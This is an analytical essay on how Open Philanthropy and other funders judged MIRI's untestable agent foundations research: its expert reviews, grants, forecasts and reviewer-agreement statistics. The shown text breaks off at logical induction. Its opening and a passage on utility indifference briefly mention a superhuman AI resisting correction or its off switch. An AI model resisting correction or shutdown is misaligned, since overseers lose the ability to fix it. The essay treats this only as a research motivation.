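# How funders judged progress in AI alignment theory that could not be tested

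## What funders had to judge and why they could not test it

AI alignment is the technical problem of designing and training highly capable AI systems so that they produce the outcomes their creators want and no others. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish it from attempts to confine such systems or limit what they can do. The concern is that a machine more capable than people, pursuing a slightly wrong goal, would have an incentive to take resources people need and to resist correction, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, reserve the word "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals.

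From about 2013 to 2020, part of alignment research was pure mathematics about idealised agents. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. This work was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI's largest funder in these years was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that became Coefficient Giving in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund run by a committee, also supported MIRI and some independent theorists. These funders wanted to know whether the research would make advanced AI safer. The research was pre-empirical, meaning that nobody could yet test its claims on working systems, so the funders relied on proxies. A proxy is something observable, such as an expert reader's opinion, that they used in place of what they wanted to know.

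### The agent foundations agenda

MIRI's mathematical programme was called agent foundations. The literature review *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes it as an attempt to formalise concepts that are still fuzzy, such as intelligence, agency and optimisation. Its core was "highly reliable agent design", the search for an agent architecture that would dependably pursue whatever objective its designers gave it. The wider agenda also included work on agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and agents that learn human values, but the papers Open Philanthropy examined in 2016 all came from the core. Soares and Fallenstein divide that core into four problems.

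One is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. Their example is a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Standard probability theory can represent doubt about which machine is in the box, but not the doubt of someone who has the full blueprint and still cannot tell where the ball will come out. If a hypothesis H logically implies an outcome E, the theory requires P(E | H) = 1, however long it would take to deduce E from H. Real reasoners are nearly always in the position of the person with the blueprint. A theory for them would need rules for assigning probabilities to outcomes when all but one are logically impossible, and for revising those probabilities as the deduction proceeds.

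Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice the best one available, supplied another problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players may cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. If a computer program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two programs cannot influence each other but must make the same move, so they get either 2 points each or 1 each. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying the program's own, and so recommends defection, which leaves each program with 1. A better theory would have to account for the logical link between the players. It would also have to settle what counts as a copy, for instance when the opponent runs the same algorithm in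 another programming language, or makes the same move only 98% of the time.

MIRI used the term Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about agents at least as capable as the reasoner. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could verify with existing techniques that a drone's software obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war would devise strategies that nobody had listed in advance. An AI system that designs a smarter successor faces the harder task, because if it could work out everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on broad grounds, most naturally that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. This argument fails in formal logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong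 enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and adding a blanket assumption of its own soundness leads to contradiction.

The remaining problem is how an agent can do induction about a world that it is part of. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives one bit of data at a time. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data, drops those that have predicted wrongly, and weights each remaining program in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The predictor is outside the world it predicts and only receives data from it. A robot is inside its world and could drop an anvil on its own head, but Solomonoff's scheme does not represent that the predicting happens in that head. MIRI wanted a counterpart of the scheme for a predictor whose own computation is part of its environment.

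### Why no experiment could settle its value

All four problems concern what an agent should do in principle, and MIRI mostly studied them assuming unlimited computing power. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on this method, defends it with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations. Shannon understood what the task consisted of, as Poe had not, even though no physical computer could finish that search and 47 years passed before the program Deep Blue beat the world champion.

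*MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay, applies the same test to alignment by asking how one would program a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Known brute-force methods treat each hypothesis about the world as a program, ignore its inner workings, and use only the score it predicts. That is enough if the goal is to maximize a score. A program that makes diamond would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and keep track of them even after replacing the model's atomic physics with quantum mechanics. Nobody knew how to write such a program, however powerful the computer.

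Experiments could have measured little about this kind of work. Formal solutions were never meant to be run, so poor performance did not count against them. When a reviewer complained that one of MIRI's algorithms needed exponential time, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". His *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) adds that earlier formalisms of ideal induction could not be computed at all, so even a doubly exponential algorithm was an advance.

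The systems that the theory was meant for did not exist. Soares and Fallenstein say that formally understanding a system means knowing exactly what problem it should solve and why this particular system will solve it. They write that work on the second part must wait until people are developing practical smarter-than-human systems. In 2014 researchers could work only on the first part, and even if they succeeded, they would still have had to connect their results to real machines.

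MIRI also doubted that tests would be enough even once there was something to test. Its standard illustration was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that mimics natural selection, to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks of the board as a radio receiver and amplified signals from nearby computers. Trials on a simulated board that left out radio reception would not have exposed this. Soares and Fallenstein infer that, with a far more powerful search process, even extensive testing needs a formal account of why the system should behave well. The example shows that tests can miss what their designers left out, but a formal model can leave out radio waves as easily as a simulation can, so the example does not show that MIRI's mathematics would have caught the omission.

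*Unbounded analysis* acknowledges the drawbacks of working this way. Nobody can run the code, so some mistakes that a computer would expose at once may go unnoticed. A theorist may also simplify away the feature that made a problem hard, or represent it with a symbol that nobody knows how to calculate. One suggested warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. Researchers apply these checks to their own work, and an outside funder could not easily tell whether they had done so.

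Funders were left with precedent. *MIRI's Approach* cites Turing and Church on computation, Kolmogorov on probability and Shannon on chess, who all laid theoretical foundations long before the practical work that drew on them. The examples are real, but they are all successes, and a funder would also need to know how many comparable efforts failed. Even the successes offered little help with a grant renewal, because the practical results came so much later. No chess program beat the world champion in a match until 1997, decades after Shannon's work.

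### Three separate questions

A funder who asks whether such research is "making progress" may mean any of three things. Nick Beckstead, the program officer who led Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation, distinguished them in an email that Soares reprints. The first was technical quality, which outside academics would judge by whether the arguments were reasonable, the results were new and hard to get, and the contribution to the subject was significant. The second was how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, whether or not the agenda was good. The third was how much additional results of the same kind would help with the risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, researchers who reviewed papers for it internally, would judge the second and third.

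The answers can differ widely for a single paper. Before the reviews came in, Soares forecast how the advisers would rate one of MIRI's papers on logical uncertainty. He gave a 45% chance that they would rate its progress on MIRI's terms as good, and a 20% chance that they would rate its importance for AI risk as good.

An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters for a grant. Suppose a funder is 90% sure that the mathematics is sound, thinks that sound mathematics has a 50% chance of completing the agenda, and thinks that a completed agenda has a 10% chance of making AI safer. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5%. Complete certainty about the mathematics would raise it only to 5%, while evidence that doubled the last figure to 20% would raise it to 9%. Reviewers find technical quality the easiest of the three to assess, but in a case like this, confirming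 it raises the total the least.

The claim that the agenda would reduce risk was hard even to state, because its supporters had different accounts of how it would help. Rice and Manheim found four. The most modest is that the work has some incidental use, such as revealing how a flawed decision procedure might fail. Another, which MIRI staff often gave, is "deconfusion", the idea that people who are less confused about agency will be better at noticing and fixing safety problems, even if no finished theory ever appears. The other two accounts require a precise theory. On the "precise specification" account, the theory must enable people to build at least one advanced AI system whose actions they can understand and predict to a satisfactory standard. On the "prediction" account, it must enable them to understand and predict any advanced AI system to that standard, however it is built. A theorem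 about an ideal reasoner could be a useful step towards deconfusion but do little to help people predict what an arbitrary neural network will do.

Soares traced most of his disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers to two other points, neither of which a proof in a MIRI paper could have settled. He thought it much harder than they did to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He may also have thought it easier than they did to use basic research to influence which kind of advanced AI arrives first.

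Funders did not always separate the quality of research from its value in reducing risk. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 grant to MIRI, it recalled having trouble judging the technical quality of MIRI's research. It then reported a very favourable review of one result and concluded that there was now a more robust case that the research might prove extremely valuable. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and may well have considered the result's value too, but praise for a result is direct evidence of its quality and only indirect evidence that it would reduce risk.

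### Reliability, validity and the likelihood ratio

One way a proxy can fail is by being unreliable, meaning that another judge would reach a different verdict on the same work. One of the papers in the 2016 review, an unfinished draft, received what Open Philanthropy called "very mixed reviews", so if a funder had asked only one reader, the verdict would have depended heavily on who that reader was.

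A proxy lacks validity if it does not track what matters, however well the judges agree. Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, argued in an email that Soares also reprints that techniques usable in a safe AI would have very simple cores. He expected reviewers to think they could have come up with such ideas themselves, and he thought a difficult proof usually marked a place where MIRI was still "flailing around". If he was right, a panel could agree unanimously on which papers were impressive and so direct money to the wrong ones. But many simple ideas are trivial, so reviewers who cannot rely on difficulty need another way to identify the useful ones.

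The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change a funder's mind. It is the probability of the observation if the research is good, divided by its probability if the research is not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Suppose a funder gives MIRI's research a one in five chance of being good, which is odds of 1 to 4, and expects a busy outside reviewer to be impressed 10% of the time if the research is good and 2% of the time if it is not. If the reviewer is impressed, the ratio is 10/2 = 5, which moves the odds to 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%. If the reviewer is not impressed, the ratio is 90/98, or about 0.92, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 19%.

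The example is close to a real dispute. Open Philanthropy records that MIRI predicted in advance that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. This amounts to claiming that the likelihood ratio for an unimpressed review is near 1, so such a review would be little evidence either way. The claim could be true, but a group with poor research might be expected to make it too. MIRI at least made it before seeing the results, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards.

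### The grants and the signs behind them

Open Philanthropy made four grants to MIRI for general support between 2016 and 2020, and published its reasons each time. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) explains that the third grant was in addition to the 2017 grant, which was still running, and that the amount reported for it includes money added in November 2019.

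| Year | Amount | Period | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year, with renewal likely | Doubt about its own unfavourable assessment: if the research had more potential than it seemed to have, supporting it could be very valuable |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive review, by one outstanding machine learning researcher, of logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements |
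| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Advantages and drawbacks much as before; a committee's combined judgement set the sum |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The same reasoning as in 2019, with the sum again set by the committee |

The four grants total about $14.6 million. The 2020 award and the money still due from the 2019 grant together covered roughly 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) predicted for the next two years. The same announcement lists $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The 2017 review is the only new technical evidence that Open Philanthropy gave for any of the increases. Its other reason that year was that it had by then made more grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. In 2020 Open Philanthropy still saw the same basic pros and cons as in its earlier write-ups, although the new grant was nearly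 three times the size of the previous one.

MIRI's funders repeatedly used five proxies to judge its research. They asked experts to read the papers and report on their quality and relevance. They took an impressive theorem as a sign that the programme behind it was making progress. They relied on the reputations of the researchers and of eminent people who vouched for them. They looked for uptake, the use of the research by people outside the group that produced it. And they treated success in hiring as evidence, reasoning that able people with other choices would not join a programme they thought had no substance.

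## Asking experts to review the papers

Before making its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked experts to read some of MIRI's recent papers closely. It had found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate because MIRI was not part of academia, its research often fell outside any established subfield, and few people clearly had the background to assess it.

### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what MIRI would gain by hiring one more researcher. Leaving out older work also made it less likely that Paul Christiano, one of the funder's four technical advisers, would have to assess research he had helped with. Three of the results were finished papers and one was a draft. MIRI presented the fifth,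 on logical induction, in person and asked the funder to keep it confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it.

The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and each written paper had two of the four as reviewers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers. It reports that two of them reviewed each paper except the one on theorem proving, for which it found only one person with the right background. That makes seven reviews, and the write-up does not explain why there were eight external reviewers.

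The two groups answered different questions, as Beckstead had planned. The external reviewers judged technical quality and commented on how clear the writing was. To measure difficulty, Open Philanthropy asked them how long someone else would need to derive the results, with suggested answers such as a month for a graduate student in the reviewer's department or six months for one of a few people in the field. It also asked them how much the results improved the understanding of good reasoning under deductive limitations, that is, when someone cannot work out everything that follows from what they know.

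The advisers' main task was to judge the paper's significance for AI safety, and comments on technical quality were optional. They had to say whether the obstacle MIRI hoped to overcome was real, how far the paper went towards overcoming it, and how promising the work was compared with other approaches to safe AI.

Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and had many conversations with its staff. After the reviews came in, the advisers met for a day with Dewey, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director, to discuss them. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the external reviews of the three finished papers and the reviews by the advisers who agreed to publication.

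### The theorem-prover paper

Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had written about HOL, or higher-order logic, a formal language in which software can check proofs. Their motivating example was a case of Vingean reflection, in which a program replaces itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to do the same, and Gödel's theorem makes it hard to meet both requirements.

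Fallenstein and Kumar dealt with this by stacking assumptions. Each level assumes that one more extremely large set, which logicians call an inaccessible cardinal, exists. If n such sets are enough to prove a formula inside the system's model of itself, then the formula is true if n + 1 of them exist. A program that starts with a large enough n can therefore approve a long chain of successors, though not an endless one. Fallenstein and Kumar also wrote software that produces the necessary proofs automatically.

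The external reviewer was impressed, and knew of no earlier general-purpose system that supported such reasoning to any chosen depth. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could start a project like this immediately, because it needed both metamathematics and software skills, and thought that one of them could finish the implementation in well under a year. But the reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and that they did not seem to have built the proof checker that such a program would need to run inside HOL. The reviewer thought non-experts could easily miss the second gap.

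Both advisers said they were not well qualified to judge the paper's technical merit. One thought the paper was a meaningful step if the obstacle was real, but doubted that the obstacle would be a problem for practical AI systems, because they could judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. This adviser rated the work about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed. The other adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected future systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb.

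Soares replied that MIRI wanted to encourage researchers in program verification to develop tools for systems that change themselves, and did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers. He added that rules of thumb probably will not work well if they approximate a method that would not work. The advisers' doubts were about what future AI would be like, so the external reviewer's praise for the engineering could not resolve them.

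### *Inductive Coherence*

Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues wanted to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic. No program can calculate a probability for every such statement while respecting all the logical relations between them. They therefore looked for a program that takes a statement and a number n and returns a provisional probability for the statement. As n grows, these probabilities must approach a fully consistent set, and the program must behave well along certain infinite sequences of statements, such as those in which each statement implies the next. They defined this property, proved some of its consequences and gave an algorithm that has it.

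Neither external reviewer was excited. One thought the theorems seemed correct but not particularly interesting, and asked why anyone should care about sequences of that kind. The algorithm's running time was doubly exponential in n. The reviewer also strongly suspected that no program could determine how close a provisional probability was to its final value, so a person who had to act on it early would have no assurance that it was accurate. After looking at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer wrote that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer had not read those papers carefully and advised taking this reaction with "a huge grain of salt".

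The other external reviewer considered the importance of the result largely subjective, and wanted a natural example in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones did not. Soares agreed that the lack of an example was a weakness, and gave one in his reply. The standard axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat these as independent, so they assign zero probability to all of them being true together and cannot be used to reason about what follows from the axioms. The paper would have been easier to judge if it had included this explanation.

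Neither reviewer estimated how hard the result would be to reproduce. One left the question blank and the other could not judge.

The adviser whose review is public thought the paper better written than most conference submissions, but doubted its relevance to safety because its result guarantees only what the program will do eventually. After any limited amount of computing, the program could still be certain of something it had not proved. A program that never detected some patterns could be quite safe if it was suitably uncertain. As an example of more promising work, the adviser cited a correction for Q-learning's systematic overestimates of how good a situation is. Q-learning is a popular way of training systems by reward. The adviser also thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result.

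### The online-learning paper

The paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor is about a forecaster who predicts a series of outcomes and learns each answer only after a delay. The delays represent long computations and can grow without limit. The forecaster can consult a set of prediction rules, called experts, and in the usual version of the problem tries to do almost as well overall as the best of them.

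That goal is impossible here, for a reason one external reviewer called trivial. If the answer to question n arrives only after about exp(n) steps, then by time T the forecaster has seen only about log T answers and cannot tell which expert to trust. The paper therefore assumed that one expert always makes the best possible prediction from the available information. It set out to prove that, under some further conditions, the forecaster's predictions eventually become as good as that expert's.

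Both external reviewers judged the paper unfavourably, but they disagreed about much of its content. One found gaps in the proof of a lemma on which the main theorem depends. The length of a sequence in the proof was random, so seeing part of the sequence could reveal information that a later step treated as unknown. The proof also took an inequality that holds for fixed numbers and applied it to a random one. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort, but concluded that the paper as written did not establish its results. The reviewer thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher with the right background could replicate the results in a couple of weeks, but would need a month or two to write a correct proof.

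The other reviewer wrote that a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two", reasoning that the paper showed only that its algorithm finishes in finite time. Elsewhere in the review, the same reviewer described the main conclusion as convergence to the best expert's performance, which is a much stronger result, so the estimate may have been for an easier problem.

The reviewers also disagreed about novelty. The one who found the gaps listed nine earlier papers and theses on learning with delays or related problems, and noted that a 2013 theorem already covered unlimited delays if they grew slowly enough. The other knew of no other paper on unlimited delays. The two reviews would have given Open Philanthropy quite different impressions of the paper's difficulty, originality and correctness, although both recommended roughly the same conclusion.

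Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and said that Taylor had published clarifications, which deal with what information the sequences contain. He did not mention the objection about the inequality in his reply. He rejected a suggestion that a standard method, which weights experts by their past success, might have done just as well, pointing out that the paper describes an environment in which that method fails. He praised the harsher review and agreed with nearly all of it.

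An adviser's public review was no more favorable. The adviser argued that the paper assumed one expert was always right, which removed most of the difficulty of reasoning about long computations from short ones.

### The verdict and the forecasts

Open Philanthropy summarised the reviewers' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem-prover paper as a notable exception. After talking with the advisers, it compared the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers would expect a supervised student to produce substantially more. The comparison was unflattering to MIRI, which had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, although the five results were only part of its work.

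The funder concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. It therefore gave MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more researchers.

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares for the probability that reviewers would find each paper "good", "meh" or "bad", and Soares wrote down his predictions.

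| Paper | Forecast for external reviews (good / meh / bad) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 10% / 65% / 25% | One review, favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two reviews, neither excited |
| Online learning | 8% / 57% / 35% | Two reviews, both unfavourable |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed reviews, unpublished |

The reviewers did not use these three grades, so matching forecasts to outcomes takes some judgement. If only the theorem-prover review counts as good, that is one of the five published external reviews. The forecasts imply an average of 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.66 good reviews out of five and, if the reviews were independent, about a 51% chance of at least one. Soares was therefore about right on how rarely MIRI's papers would impress outsiders, but he did not foresee that the theorem-prover paper would be the one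 to do so. He had expected most people not to understand it.

Soares was better at predicting what the critics would object to. He expected most reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to find the mathematics correct, but to doubt that it was hard and not see what problem it solved. One reviewer wrote something close to this, though Soares had the advantage of having already seen reviews from an AI conference. He also correctly predicted complaints that the online-learning paper ignored standard simplifications.

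His clearest mistake was about the papers' correctness. He said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer did.

### What a poor review was worth

MIRI's advance warning implied that a poor review would be weak evidence. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed 80% of the time when a group has made real progress and 95% of the time when it has not. A funder who initially thought there was a 50% chance of real progress should then lower that estimate to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46%, after one poor review.

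With the same numbers, a good review is four times as likely if there has been progress as if there hasn't (20% against 5%), so it raises the probability of progress from 50% to 80%. Four independent poor reviews would lower it from 50% to about 33%, and adding one good review would bring it up to about 67%. By MIRI's argument, the five published external reviews would together be mildly encouraging.

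That estimate is too generous, because two reviews of one paper are not independent and the favourable review was about an unusual paper. Soares says MIRI chose it mainly for Kumar's contribution on theorem proving, and Kumar was already a major contributor to HOL. A paper like that might well impress a specialist even if MIRI's wider programme was making no progress. If the chance of a good review without progress was 15% instead of 5%, a good review would be only 1.3 times as likely with progress as without it.

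The calculation also reduces each review to a single verdict, which leaves out the most useful parts. Another mathematician can check whether a proof has a gap. Soares's forecast shows that he did not expect reviewers to find one, so the gap they found was evidence about how carefully MIRI had checked that paper, even if a reviewer's being unimpressed was not.

### Objections to the review

MIRI had a reason to expect specialists to undervalue its work. Soares explained that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science, hoping that some deep problems were easy and had merely been neglected. He called this picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". Specialists might then find the results too simple, as Yudkowsky had also predicted.

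Soares also thought the review had separated two papers that belonged together. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to respect logical relations between statements. The online-learning paper gives a way to learn from patterns, such as that a distant digit of pi is as likely to be 3 as 5. Soares did not find either algorithm very interesting, but he was interested that the simplest ways of achieving the two aims seemed incompatible, and that trying to reconcile them had led MIRI to logical induction. He had told Beckstead beforehand that he counted the two papers as one result. He also gave a 70% chance that Christiano would think the papers together were real progress on logical uncertainty.

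This is a fair complaint about the external reviews, none of which discusses the two papers together. It applies less to the advisers. The one who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* knew that MIRI had a second notion of good reasoning and that MIRI was finding the two hard to reconcile. The adviser thought this problem was perhaps more interesting than the paper itself and could imagine it leading somewhere, but was still not very optimistic.

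Another objection is that the review rewarded proving theorems more than building a theory. In an email before the reviews, Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI safety mostly consists of stating problems clearly. His example was utility indifference, the problem of designing an AI that does not care whether people use its off switch. He thought even a failed solution had been valuable, because it showed later researchers an open problem where they might otherwise have seen only a joke about off switches. A reviewer who is asked how long a student would need to derive a result takes the question as given and gives no credit to whoever thought of it.

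That does weaken the comparison with a graduate student, to the extent that the advisers had the difficulty of the proofs in mind. But the reviewers also criticised the theory. The question about why *Inductive Coherence* picked out certain sequences was about whether its central definition was the right one. Similarly, a reviewer of the online-learning paper argued that a forecaster facing several types of computation needs to know which type each question belongs to, and that MIRI's setup left this out. Soares answered that MIRI wanted a forecaster that could face all computations at once and learn to predict the predictable ones. He added that the algorithm was in fact given an identifying number for each machine. This exchange was about how to frame the problem, so the reviewers did not ignore theory-building.

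The choice of papers may also have counted against MIRI. The review did not include a paper on the grain of truth problem, which is whether players who learn about one another can start with beliefs that allow for what the others will actually do. Soares had put the chance of a good external review for this paper at over 40%, higher than for any of the four that outsiders read. The funder may have left it out to avoid a conflict of interest, since Christiano had co-written earlier work on the same question, but the published record does not establish the reason.

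MIRI's argument that reviewers would need much more discussion than they had time for is harder to accept in full. One adviser's experience supports it. After talking to the other reviewers, the adviser who assessed the online-learning paper added a connection between logical uncertainty and safety that they had not appreciated at first. Very flexible models might avoid some errors that come from wrong assumptions, but they would need more computing power than anyone has, and a theory of logical uncertainty might help with that shortage. However, the adviser's rating of the paper stayed low.

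Dewey had far more time than an ordinary reviewer, and Open Philanthropy still said it was unconvinced after "a great deal of effort". If the case for MIRI's agenda was sound but could not be conveyed in 100 hours of study with access to its staff, no reviewer could realistically have recognized that it was sound. Soares partly accepted this, writing that mathematical intuitions about which problems to pursue are very hard to pass on. He expected them to become easier to judge as MIRI built a record of solving or failing to solve problems.

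Open Philanthropy also mentions, as evidence in MIRI's favor, that Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Longer study may have helped him see its value. But people also spend longer on subjects they already find promising, and one adviser's example is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

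### How often expert reviewers agree

Disagreements like the one over the online-learning paper are common in other fields. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. An application's result seemed to depend more on which reviewer got it than on the research it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a university account of the study, gives one reason. Each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses they found into a score.

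*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of grant reviewing, covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The correlation averaged between 0.50 and 0.65 across the funders, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Reviewers' habits of scoring high or low accounted for only about 3% of the disagreement, so replacing a few harsh reviewers would have changed little.

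Hesselberg and colleagues also list earlier estimates of a single reviewer's reliability, which range from 0.17 to 0.37. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k reviewers as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one. With r = 0.26, the figure for the Austrian Science Fund, the average of two reviewers has a reliability of only 0.41. Reaching 0.75 would take between 6 and 15 reviewers, depending on the estimate. Open Philanthropy had at most two external reviewers and two advisers for each paper, and the two groups answered different questions.

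*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, however, found very high agreement, even before discussion, among experts who rated proposals for European research fellowships and training. The high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes modest agreement as typical of grant review in every discipline and country. It attributes this mostly to reviewers caring about different aspects of a proposal, not to incompetence. The two external reviews of the online-learning paper fit that explanation. One reviewer went through the proof in detail, while the other mainly objected that the problem was too general to be useful.

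Conferences offer a closer comparison, because their reviewers read finished papers in computer science. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, secretly sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). Committees that accepted the same proportion of papers at random would have disagreed about 35%. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports a similar result from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2014, where the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

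Estimates from 2026 suggest that reviewers still often disagree. Using nine years of public reviews from another machine learning conference, ICLR, Huang (2026) estimated in *The Review Lottery* that two committees would disagree 20–25% of the time. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, one version understated the disagreement, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared how different reviewers ranked pairs of papers from 46 conferences and found that they agreed 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Each reviewer in this comparison was an imaginary one made by combining different people's scores, which probably lowered the figure.

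Reviewers agree more often on what to reject than on what to accept. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one turned down about half of the papers that the other accepted, whereas only 15% of rejected papers would have been accepted on a second review. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports the same pattern among grant reviewers. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for weak applications and 33–35% for the top ones.

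Reviewers who reject most papers will often agree on rejections by chance. If two reviewers each reject three quarters of all papers at random, the second will agree with 75% of the first one's rejections but only 25% of the acceptances. So when two people both dislike a MIRI paper, their agreement is weak evidence if people like them dislike most such papers anyway. The theorem-prover paper's good review also calls for caution, because it came from a single outside reader and a second reader is less likely to repeat a favourable verdict than an unfavourable one.

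Even a unanimous decision can be unreliable. Beygelzimer and colleagues found 24 papers on which each committee was unanimous but the two committees reached opposite decisions. Discussion does not necessarily make reviews more reliable either. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an NIH simulation that measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would predict. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so the opinion each panel had settled on was not shared by the others. Open Philanthropy's day-long meeting may have clarified the arguments, but any consensus it produced, such as the advisers' doubts about the work's value if deep learning led quickly to advanced AI, was not a set of independent judgments.

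The 2016 verdict still has some value despite these studies. Several people reading different papers reached similar conclusions about MIRI, and combining their opinions should cancel out some individual quirks, but not a bias they all shared, such as a computer scientist's preference for efficient algorithms. Their agreement also does not show that reviewers can recognise research that will matter later. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a literature survey that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

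Open Philanthropy could have tested MIRI's warning more directly by giving the same reviewers comparable theoretical papers from other groups. That would have shown how often good foundational work impressed them, which was what the funder and MIRI disagreed about. Open Philanthropy did not mention such a comparison in its account of the review.

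## Reading a theorem as a sign of progress: logical induction

Reviewers saw little value in *Inductive Coherence* and the online-learning paper, but MIRI's attempt to reconcile the two led to logical induction. MIRI had kept this result confidential during the review and published it in September 2016. A theorem appeals to funders as a sign of progress because mathematicians can check it even when there is no working system to test, but how strong a sign it is depends on exactly what it proves.

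### Two methods that did not fit together

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes far too long to run. Someone who knows this should assign probabilities that add up to 1 to the three possible outputs for a new input. *Inductive Coherence* set out rules of this kind, including one for sequences of triplets of statements in which exactly one statement in each triplet is provably true. Far enough along the sequence, the probabilities in each triplet must add up to nearly 1.

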